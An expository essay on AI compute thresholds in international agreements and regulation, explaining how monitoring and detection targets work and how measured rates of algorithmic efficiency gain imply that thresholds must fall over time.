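# Algorithmic efficiency gains and the lowering of AI compute detection thresholds over time

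## What a compute threshold is and how it is monitored

A compute threshold is a legal limit stated as an amount of computation. Anyone who trains an AI model with more than that amount has to notify a regulator, ask permission or stop. Governments already use mild versions. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and protect it against theft. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a 2023 American executive order that required reports to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump has since revoked the order.

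Several groups have proposed a much stronger measure, an international agreement under which states would ban the largest training runs and check on one another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a convenient example because it includes a full treaty text and gives unusually explicit numbers. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants governments to halt work on AI far beyond human ability until developers can build it safely.

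### Training compute and capability

To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) instead measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens the amount of computation used to the distance a car has travelled. On that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. If it ran at that speed for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

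A developer can work out the total training compute before training starts. The common rule of thumb for language models is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Regulators care about training compute because models trained with more of it tend to be better. Scaling laws describe the regular relationship researchers have found between training compute and a model's loss, which measures the error in its predictions. Models with lower loss are usually better at practical tasks, and more capable models usually have greater potential for harm. Heim and Koessler point out that none of these three correlations is perfect, so compute is a very crude proxy for risk. The relationship between loss and ability is particularly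 uneven. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from scoring that gives no credit for partly correct answers, but that may be the right way to score arithmetic and many dangerous tasks.

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tested how well training compute serves as a proxy for capability in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regressed each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, on its training compute, release period and developer. Compute accounted for 80–90% of the performance of the highest-scoring models, but explained only 32% of the variation across the whole sample. Even among models from one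 company, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

Some of that 41-fold spread probably reflects specialisation or tuning, which a single benchmark can't separate from general ability. The pattern still matters for setting a FLOP threshold. Compute is a fairly good guide to who can build the strongest model at a given moment, but a poor guide to what a skilled developer can do with a modest amount of it, and a ban pushes everyone towards using modest amounts. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that compute tracks capability only roughly, but should track it better where an agreement also restricts research on algorithms.

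### Why agreements limit compute rather than capability

Training compute is known in advance, so a developer can tell whether a planned run would exceed the threshold, and an inspector can refuse the run before it begins. A limit on capability would target what people fear more directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do until it has been trained, and by then the dangerous model exists. Scaling laws don't solve this problem because they predict loss, which has no fixed meaning in terms of real tasks, and they assume that algorithms and data quality stay the same.

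Compute is also unusual in leaving physical evidence. Chips are harder to copy than algorithms or data, and large numbers of them need buildings, electricity and cooling. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues for verifying compute on these grounds, and notes that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Models are much harder to inspect, and in the board's assessment, current techniques cannot reliably verify their inner workings to another party.

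Compute is not a good measure of danger. The European Commission calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the most appropriate one for now, in guidelines summarised in Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Heim and Koessler would use a compute threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer scrutiny. They think tests of the model should then determine which safeguards it needs, apart from a few precautions that regulators could lift later.

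That arrangement works if society can tolerate a dangerous model existing while it is being tested, and Scher and colleagues think it cannot. Once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm when someone merely runs it, authorities have to control its use as well as its training, which would mean far more intrusive inspection. The two camps could therefore agree on how crude the proxy is and still disagree about a ban, because they have very different views of how bad it would be to let one dangerous model through.

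### Three kinds of limit

The MIRI draft contains three limits that are easy to confuse. The *prohibition threshold*, which the draft calls the Strict Threshold, is the training compute above which an agreement bans a run. The draft sets it at 10^24 FLOP. A run at that limit would cost around a million dollars, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Existing models have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training, because many of their parameter files are public and cannot be recalled by treaty.

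The *monitoring threshold* is the level of training compute, set below the ban, above which a developer must declare a run and submit it to approval or oversight. The draft sets it at 10^22 FLOP. To train between this threshold and the ban, a developer must first hand over the code, access to the data and an estimate of the total operations, and must have written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The agreement's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause.

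The *cluster threshold* counts chips, whereas the other two limits count operations. It is the number of connected chips above which the owner must declare a facility and accept monitoring, whatever the chips are used for. Since chips differ in speed, the draft measures them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the speed of a single NVIDIA H100, set at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. The limit is 16 H100-equivalents, hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips count as connected if they are in the same place, if fast enough links join them, or if they work on a job together. The owner of three servers with eight H100s each, all in one building, would therefore have to declare them. The draft also caps the cluster's total memory, to make it harder to split a forbidden run among many small groups of chips.

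Other proposals set different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Four give specific figures, with bans starting at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Two of those four state their facility limits directly in FLOP/s, one requiring a license from 10^17 and the other from 10^18. These limits correspond to roughly 100 and 1,000 H100 chips running at their 16-bit speed.

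### From operations to chips

An inspector looking for hidden facilities needs to know how many chips a forbidden run would take. One formula connects the two kinds of limit:

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that training achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so utilization is always below 100%.

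Take the draft's own example, a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could stay undeclared. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilization, which they call realistic but optimistic, and FP8 precision, meaning that the chip works with 8-bit numbers. At FP8 an H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed, and the draft counts each of those operations in full. The cluster then manages

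16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At that rate, an undeclared cluster could cross the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in about 7.3 days. Reaching the prohibited level of 10^24 would take a hundred times as long, or about two years. Both times double if the cluster uses 16-bit numbers instead.

The figures change quickly as facilities get larger. The table assumes the same precision and utilization for every cluster, which somewhat overstates the performance of the largest ones, because it is harder to keep many chips busy at once.

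| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days |

The same formula also gives the number of chips needed to perform a given amount of computation in a given time. A developer who wants 10^24 FLOP within 90 days needs about 130 H100s. If better methods cut the required compute to a third, 43 would be enough. Converting a FLOP limit into a facility size therefore requires an assumption about how long a violator would be willing to wait. A violator willing to wait two years could use a very small facility.

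### What monitors undertake to find

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides monitoring into checking that declared uses of chips are what their owners claim and making sure that there are no undeclared uses. To check declared uses, inspectors can rerun parts of a job and compare the results. They can also estimate from power readings how much work the chips in a building have done, then check whether the declared jobs account for it. To rule out undeclared uses, inspectors have to account for all the work done at the data centres they know about. They also have to make sure there are no other data centres, using sources that range from satellite images to whistleblowers.

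A regime's *detection target* is the smallest violation it is meant to catch. Its designers have to set one because no inspectorate can find everything. The target can be an amount of training, a number of hidden chips, or both. Baker and colleagues in effect set one when they limit their study to the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. They exclude smaller activity because overseeing it would mean intruding on modest computer clusters and even consumer hardware, and because methods that rely on random sampling and approximation may not be able to tell a small violation from statistical noise.

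That target, two thousand H100s running for two months, amounts to about 10^25 FLOP at the precision and utilization used above, ten times the prohibition threshold in MIRI's draft. A regime that guaranteed detection only of violations that large could miss a run several times over the threshold, in a facility a hundred times larger than the draft allows to go undeclared. MIRI says that clusters of 16 H100s probably can't be monitored reliably, although a run lasting two years might be detected.

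The two approaches would also diverge over time. Baker and colleagues chose their definition to roughly track the amount of compute used near the frontier of AI development, and that amount has been rising. An agreement meant to keep a particular capability out of reach has to track the least compute that could produce it.

The minimum training compute needed for a given level of performance is falling as algorithms and data improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) defines algorithmic improvement as this reduction in compute. A limit meant to block a capability must fall as the minimum falls, and so must the smallest amount of compute that monitors must be able to detect. Monitors then have to find smaller facilities, which are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

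## Which efficiency gains matter to a threshold, and when it should fall

### Efficiency gains and effective compute

On a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, any given set of training methods produces a rising curve. When researchers find a better method, the curve moves to the left, and each level of capability takes less compute than before. The compute efficiency gain is the old compute requirement divided by the new one. If a level of capability that used to take 10^24 FLOP now takes 2.5 × 10^23, the gain is 4.

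A developer who still uses 10^24 FLOP gets a model that would have taken 4 × 10^24 FLOP with the old methods. The larger figure is the run's *effective compute*, meaning its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses this definition in a newsletter article on software progress. Epoch AI warns in the same article that the gain may vary with the size of the run, since some methods save proportionally more compute in large runs than in small ones.

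Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, turned the idea into an equation that they could fit to data. They started from a scaling law in which a model's loss depends on its number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain however large the model and its data became, and A, B, α and β are constants. Ho and colleagues then assumed that better methods act as if they multiplied the parameters and the data, by factors that grow exponentially. After t years, a model with N parameters and D tokens performs as well as one with N × e^(at) parameters and D × e^(bt) tokens would have done at the start. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so

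effective compute = 6ND × e^((a+b)t)

The compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by the efficiency factor g = e^(a+b). A limit meant to block that capability, if it starts at T, should therefore fall to T/g^t after t years. With g = 3, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP within two years.

A treaty limit has to stay in plain FLOP, and somebody has to keep lowering it, because effective compute is hard to define and verify. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute promising but advise regulators not to use it yet. It is defined by performance on a particular test, and researchers haven't agreed on which one. Loss is a poor predictor of performance on real tasks, and developers can game benchmarks. As with capability, nobody can be sure of a run's effective compute until the model exists, and an outside inspector might need to see trade secrets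 to check it.

Only better methods and better data call for that change. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a broader measure, the performance a developer gets per dollar, which also improves when chips get cheaper. Cheaper chips let more people afford a forbidden run, but the run still takes the same number of operations. The EU AI Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons for updating its threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect this reflects a misunderstanding. However, faster chips make inspection harder because the same number of H100-equivalents fits into a smaller room.

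### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

*Catch-up progress* is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model has already reached. Researchers can observe it from each model's score, release date and training compute. *Frontier progress* is the gain that better methods bring to the most capable models at a given compute budget. It is harder to observe because it involves a comparison with something that never happened, such as a developer in 2014 building a model as good as those of 2023 with 2014 methods.

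Ho and colleagues calculated, by extrapolating from their results, that better methods between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. They found no gain of that size in their data, and probably nobody in 2014 trained a language model with enough compute for a direct comparison. They also caution that their work is not compelling evidence that developers can train extremely small models to match much larger ones.

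The two rates can be quite different, because a developer who is catching up has advantages that a developer at the frontier lacks. It knows the goal is achievable, may have a rough idea of how the leader reached it, and can often train on the leader's output.

If an agreement aims to stop people from reproducing a model that already exists, only catch-up progress matters. The limit has to stay below the smallest amount of compute known to be enough to match that model. A technique that improves the best models but doesn't reduce the compute needed to match the old one doesn't affect the limit.

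A limit is harder to calibrate when the agreement aims to prevent a capability that no model has reached, as MIRI's draft does. Its designers have to guess how much compute the capability would take with present methods, then set the limit lower by some margin. Suppose they guess 10^26 FLOP and ban runs above 10^24, a margin of 100. Frontier progress reduces that margin, and no one can measure how much is left without a model that has the capability. If the limit never moves, a margin of M lasts for log M / log g years, where g is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. With g = 3, a margin of 100 would last 4.2 years.

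If somebody does reach the capability, in a hidden facility or in a country outside the agreement, the compute others need to match it then falls at the catch-up rate. Designers of such an agreement need to know both rates but can directly observe only catch-up progress.

### Distilled models

Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of BERT, an early language model, with 40% fewer parameters. Training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Counting only that compute, the efficiency gain is more than thirtyfold.

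The DistilBERT experiment is no evidence that so little compute would have been enough without BERT. DistilBERT learned from BERT, which had already been trained, and the two training runs together took 103% of the compute used to train BERT alone.

How far distillation should lower a threshold therefore depends on whether a violator can obtain a teacher model. If public models already have a capability, a violator can download a teacher, so a limit meant to prevent new copies of that capability should fall by the full distillation gain. If no model has the capability, there is no teacher, and rates of catch-up progress that include distilled models will overstate how fast the limit must fall. Once a violator trains the first model with the capability and its outputs or parameters get out, everyone else can train a student with a small fraction of the compute.

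Weaker models can still help to train stronger ones, for instance by writing or filtering training data. Some of the gain therefore remains without a perfect teacher, but it is harder to estimate.

Regulators also have to decide which compute to count. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose counting all computation that updates the final model's parameters, plus any that produces training material specific to that model. If a fixed teacher model supplies such material, they would count the compute it uses to produce answers but not the compute used to train it. They would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, partly because an auditor would struggle to tell whether a dataset contains any or which model wrote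 it. They acknowledge that a recital of the AI Act suggests otherwise, since it lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

Under their rule, a distilled model would look like a small run. A stricter rule that added the teacher's training compute would raise the figures for developers who declare their work. It would not help an inspector find a hidden facility, because a violator who has downloaded a teacher needs only enough chips to train the student.

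### Better data

Developers can also save compute by choosing better training data. Ho and colleagues' estimates include these savings because they can't be separated from improvements in algorithms. The distinction doesn't matter for setting a threshold, since the compute required falls in either case, but an agreement that restricted research on algorithms would not limit gains from data.

Epoch AI's article argues that most of the recent improvement in algorithmic efficiency probably comes from data, as developers have replaced raw web text with filtered and often machine-written text aimed at the tasks they care about. It compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later, and finds the differences in their design too small to explain the likely gain in efficiency. The author isn't fully convinced that data is the main cause, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled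 models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

Gains from data are often narrow. Erben and colleagues cite work on a set of school mathematics problems where models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Specialised synthetic data and about 2% more training compute raised the score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68%. Another with 125 million parameters reached 63%. But the small models seemed to lack the larger ones' ability to reason across different subjects.

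Someone who set a threshold by that test alone would conclude that the compute needed for mathematical reasoning had collapsed. Negotiators can discount much of this gain if their agreement is concerned with general ability, but not if a narrow skill is enough to cause a catastrophe. Pilz and colleagues worry that tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, could help people develop biological weapons. AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a hundredth of the monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft, so no realistic lowering of a general limit would catch a run of that size.

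### Compute spent in use

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. This takes more inference compute, the computation used to run a model, but they can outperform an ordinary model trained with the same amount of compute. On a graph of capability against training compute, this looks like an efficiency gain, although some of the compute has moved from training to use. Erben and colleagues list this shift among the reasons training compute has become a weaker guide to capability.

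Whether a training limit should fall by the full apparent gain depends on how often the model has to do the dangerous task. A group that wants one design for a pathogen can run one very long computation, so the limit should fall by the full gain. If the harm requires thousands of copies working for months, as a large campaign of automated hacking might, every copy has to run such long computations. The group then still needs a large stock of chips, which the cluster threshold also covers.

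Reasoning also makes training harder to separate from use, because a model can learn by attempting problems and receiving a score, and the attempts take compute. The extreme case in Erben and colleagues' study is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from it took about 10^11 FLOP. The study's rule counts both, whereas a rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the total.

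Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, the large initial training run. The fine-tuning that follows usually took about 1% as much compute, and they thought measuring it would be impractical. Their advice is less sound now, because DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released a few months later, used roughly 20% of its compute after pre-training. Erben and colleagues admit they wouldn't have predicted such a shift a year earlier.

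Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and suggest that regulators might set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. This margin is particularly useful because a new technique can also improve models trained years earlier, which a limit on new training runs cannot cover.

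### Sudden jumps

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, gives some reason to doubt Heim and Koessler's expectation that better algorithms will weaken a compute threshold gradually. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and Ho and colleagues later estimated how much compute it saved. They predicted the loss of a transformer and of an earlier kind of model with the same parameters and data, then calculated how far they could shrink the transformer before its predicted loss was no better than the earlier model's. Their central estimate is a 7.2× gain, equivalent to nearly two years of average algorithmic progress. For a training run of only 10^22 FLOP, the estimate is 6.6×, so the gain isn't confined to the largest models.

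The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.3× to 45.7×, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that experiments are better suited to measuring a single innovation than their statistical method is. They also cite an earlier comparison on English-to-French translation, in which a transformer matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute.

Even the central estimate, a gain of 7.2×, would make inspectors' work harder. At the speed assumed in MIRI's draft, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 130 H100s for 90 days. After a 7.2× gain, a developer could get the same result in the same time with 18 H100s, just above the 16 that the draft allows to go undeclared. With a gain at the top of the confidence interval, the developer would need only three.

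If the limit follows a schedule based on the average rate of progress, a jump like this would leave it several times too high once developers knew how to use the new method. It would stay too high until the next review or until the schedule caught up. Regulators would have some time to respond, since developers need to learn a new design before they get its full benefit. To be safe, an agreement must either allow the limit to be cut between scheduled reviews or include a margin at least as large as the biggest expected jump. On Ho and colleagues' figures, a tenfold margin would cover the central estimate for the transformer but not the upper one.

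### Limits that follow risk and limits that follow the frontier

Whether a compute threshold should fall depends on its purpose. Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds meant to catch models that pose a given level of risk from thresholds meant to catch the most advanced models of the day. The first kind should fall as algorithms become more efficient, but the second has to rise because developers keep using more compute to train the most advanced models.

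Heim and Koessler read the EU AI Act as an example of a threshold that should rise. The Act is concerned with models whose capabilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced" ones. They argue that if legislators had meant the most advanced models at a particular date, the Act would have given the date. Erben and colleagues also think a compute threshold works best as a way to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one would capture older models that probably don't pose systemic risks, and more of them than the regulator could examine properly. To keep the threshold up to date, they suggest setting it at a fixed fraction of the compute used in the largest known training run, such as a tenth.

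The two approaches diverge quickly. Heim and Koessler put the growth in training compute at about fourfold a year. Suppose both limits start at 10^25 FLOP and the efficiency factor is 3 a year. After three years, the limit that follows the frontier has risen to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, while the limit that follows a fixed capability has fallen to 3.7 × 10^23, a difference of more than 1,700-fold.

A rising threshold suits a regulator with few staff who wants early notice of what the leading companies are building. It would not work as a ban, because it would permit more capable models every year. If every government banned training runs above the threshold, the largest lawful run would stay at the threshold, and a threshold defined by the largest run would have no reason to rise.

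A threshold that holds risk constant may not hold capability constant, because the risk from a given capability can change. Better security or institutions may help society cope with what a model can do, and the threshold could then fall more slowly than the compute needed to reach that capability, or even rise. Regulators may also discover that models they had restricted out of caution are harmless. Heim and Koessler conclude that efficiency gains set only an upper bound on how fast a threshold must fall. That seems too reassuring, since the changes they list as relevant include the number of people who want to misuse AI and their ability to do it. If either grew, the same capability would become more dangerous, and the threshold would have to fall faster than efficiency gains alone required.

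A lower threshold is also more expensive to enforce. As training gets cheaper, it covers start-ups and university groups, and a regulator has to supervise many more developers. Heim and Koessler treat this as a possible argument for raising the threshold. For an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe, the expense is a reason to doubt how long governments would keep enforcing the threshold, but it doesn't make the models any safer.

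### Whether defenders can stay ahead

The most serious argument against lowering a threshold is that by the time a dangerous capability becomes cheap, the people who had it first will have built defences. Pilz and colleagues frame this argument using two effects of better efficiency, borrowed from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020). The *access effect* is that more people can reach a given capability, and the *performance effect* is that everyone gets more capability for the same investment.

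Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large company, a smaller company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to do so first, then the smaller company, and finally the individual. By the time the individual can train a model with X, the large company can train a much better one. In practice the gap may be wider, because leading companies have increased their spending faster than others and keep many of their discoveries secret.

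The company can use its lead defensively, for example by finding weaknesses in widely used software and having them repaired before weaker models can exploit them. It can also run more copies of its models than an attacker can. If this works, a capability that was dangerous when it first appeared may be tolerable once ordinary developers have it. Regulators could then concentrate on the frontier and let older capabilities spread.

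The formula for how long a margin lasts also gives the time available. If the leader uses R times as much compute as a rival whose budget stays fixed, the rival reaches the leader's present capability after log R / log g years. A hundredfold advantage lasts a little over four years with g = 3, and two years with g = 10. Cheaper hardware shortens the period if the rival's budget is fixed in dollars. The period ends immediately if the leader publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them.

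Pilz and colleagues do not claim that a lead guarantees safety. Companies may not build defences unless governments pay for them, and the defences can be intrusive. Protecting people from manipulation by AI, for example, might mean monitoring their private messages. The leader's advantage also shrinks if there is a point beyond which a better model is no more useful for the task.

A better model doesn't always help the defender. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how proteins behave, which might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. Defence could also fail if the danger comes from the model itself. If nobody knows how to control models above a certain level, the leader can't safely use its own for protection. The leader might recognise the danger and not deploy its model, but rising efficiency would bring others to the same level,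 and one of them might deploy theirs.

For capabilities like these, a single violation may be enough, so the risk depends on how many people could commit one. Suppose each group able to train such a model has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten groups and 63% with a hundred. The access effect raises the number of groups each year, and a better model for the leader does not reduce it.

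The argument from defence is therefore fairly good for threats such as ordinary cybercrime, where damage is limited and defenders can repair it. It is weak for engineered pathogens and for AI that nobody can control, which are the reasons people give for wanting a ban. A ban would also undermine the defenders' lead, because law-abiding developers would all have to stop at the same limit, while a violator could go beyond it and still benefit from every published efficiency gain.

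Pilz and colleagues see the same difficulty with a pause agreed among leading developers. They think such a pause would probably work only while few actors had access to the dangerous capability, and that a long one would require strict international oversight of compute. They doubt that governments could fully control the technology's spread even with that oversight.

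## Measured rates of algorithmic progress

The best-known figure for the efficiency factor, about 3× a year, comes from Ho and colleagues' study of language models released up to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for governments, still gives 2–6× a year, citing a 2024 study. Estimates from newer models range from about 3× to 60× a year. Compounded over three years, a rate of 3× cuts the compute needed for a capability 27-fold, 10× cuts it 1,000-fold, and 60× cuts it more than 200,000-fold.

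Nearly all the estimates are based on how much compute went into each model, how capable the model is and when it came out. Developers often keep the compute secret, and capability is hard to compare over many years because models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark. Epoch AI considers this shortage of good data the main reason the estimates are so uncertain.

### ImageNet and the choice of target

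Hernandez and Brown published an early estimate in 2020. They rebuilt popular open-source image-recognition models and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012, on the ImageNet photo collection. Ho and colleagues report that the compute required had fallen by a factor of 44. Over seven years, that is about 1.7× a year, or a halving roughly every 16 months.

Hernandez and Brown rebuilt the models, so they didn't have to guess how much compute other people had used. But their result depends on their choice of AlexNet as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* shows that the measured pace can vary about tenfold depending on the benchmark and the target score. If the target is easy, an old design can reach it with a little more compute, so better methods seem to have reduced compute only slightly. If the target is hard, the old design might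 need an enormous amount of compute, so the reduction looks huge. This is a problem for anyone drafting a ban, because the capabilities they fear are hard targets.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) avoided choosing a target by fitting an equation that relates performance to compute, data and time, and calculating a single rate from it. They found that the compute needed for image recognition halved every nine months. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) describes this rate as effectively an average over many targets. The approach needs more data than researchers usually have, and it assumes a particular scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right.

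### Language models up to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They collected more than 400 models with results on three standard sets of text, two of them taken from Wikipedia. Most of the results came from about 200 published papers. Only 231 of the models had the loss, publication date, number of parameters and training data size that the analysis needed. Ho and colleagues then removed about 50 of these by using at most three models from any one paper.

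"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates the rates of improvement that best explain why newer models had a lower loss than older ones with the same number of parameters and amount of training data. It compares about 90 versions of its equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The preferred version explained about 91% of the variation in those held-out results. It implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain per year (1.8 to 6.4).

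That interval assumes the preferred equation is correct. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best versions, the median hardly changed, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, or from 1.6× to 256× a year. Versions that let the scaling law change over time did nearly as well as the preferred one, so the data aren't enough to determine whether better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest they don't, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats those experiments as conclusive evidence against the usual kind of equation.

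Developers also increased their compute while their methods improved, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out better fine-tuning and prompting. Its data also end before developers began training models to reason at length, so its estimate is probably too low for today's training as a whole.

Ho and colleagues also compared progress before and after several dates between 2016 and 2020 to see whether the rate had changed. They found a pronounced difference only when they split the data at the start of 2017, and no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up. The higher estimates from later studies could mean that progress accelerated after 2023, or only that those studies count gains that Ho and colleagues excluded.

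### A statistical model of compute and capability

Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind tried to solve the benchmark problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025). Ho was again the lead author, and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind was a co-author.

The first step was to put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. A model scores 50% when the two are equal, and its expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as C moves above D. Two models can therefore be compared even if they were never given the same tests. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65.

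The next step relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is the capability gained from more compute, b is the quality of the algorithms and data, and the logarithm is natural. Compute and methods improved at the same time, so the researchers estimated k separately from b, within families of models that share the same algorithms and data and differ mainly in size. They had enough information for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability.

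With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. The efficiency factor follows from asking how much less compute would give the same C after b has risen by that amount:

g = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which was estimated from 12 models. Because k divides another number inside an exponent, a small error has a large effect on g. LLaMA 2 gives k = 0.20 and an efficiency factor of 4, while LLaMA 3.1 gives k = 0.12 and a factor of 20. Across the three families, the confidence intervals range from 1× to 50×. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

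They also tried other ways of analysing the data:

- Their main estimate left out distilled models. Including them added a fourth family and gave about 5×.
- Estimating k from all the models at once gave 2.7×, with an interval from 1.1× to 6.5×. This is probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, so compute gets some of the credit for the methods.
- Fitting compute and release date together by ordinary least squares gave 20×, with an interval from 7× to 40×. Here too it is hard to separate the two causes.
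- Following the models with the best algorithms and data, rather than the most capable models, gave about 9×, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

The last of these is more relevant to a compute limit than the main estimate of 6×. The most capable model at a given time may lead because it had a very large budget, but a violator trying to stay below a limit would copy whichever developer used compute most efficiently.

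### A line through the cheapest models

Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, used a more direct method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). He took most of his compute estimates from Epoch AI. For capability he used the Intelligence Index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. The method has five steps:

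1. Choose a score and list the models that reached it, in order of release.
2. Keep the first model, then keep a later one only if it took less training compute than every model before it.
3. Plot the release dates of the remaining models against the logarithm of their training compute.
4. Fit a straight line. If it falls by one power of ten a year, the efficiency factor is 10.
5. Repeat this for other scores and combine the slopes.

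These are Scher's results for models whose compute estimates he considered reasonably reliable:

| Score reached | Models on the line | First and last model | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× |
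| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 6× |

The extremes come from converting changes over short periods into yearly rates. At a score of 50, the line joins two models released 36 days apart, and its slope implies that the second took only about 7% less compute, which becomes 2× over a year. At 45, the line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth as much, on the available estimates. The fitted line falls about 300-fold in under seven months, or 30,000× a year. Scher acknowledges that nobody improved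 algorithms tenfold in that week. The Rosetta paper gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 roughly matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute. Naively annualizing that gap would give 5^12, or 244 million, times a year.

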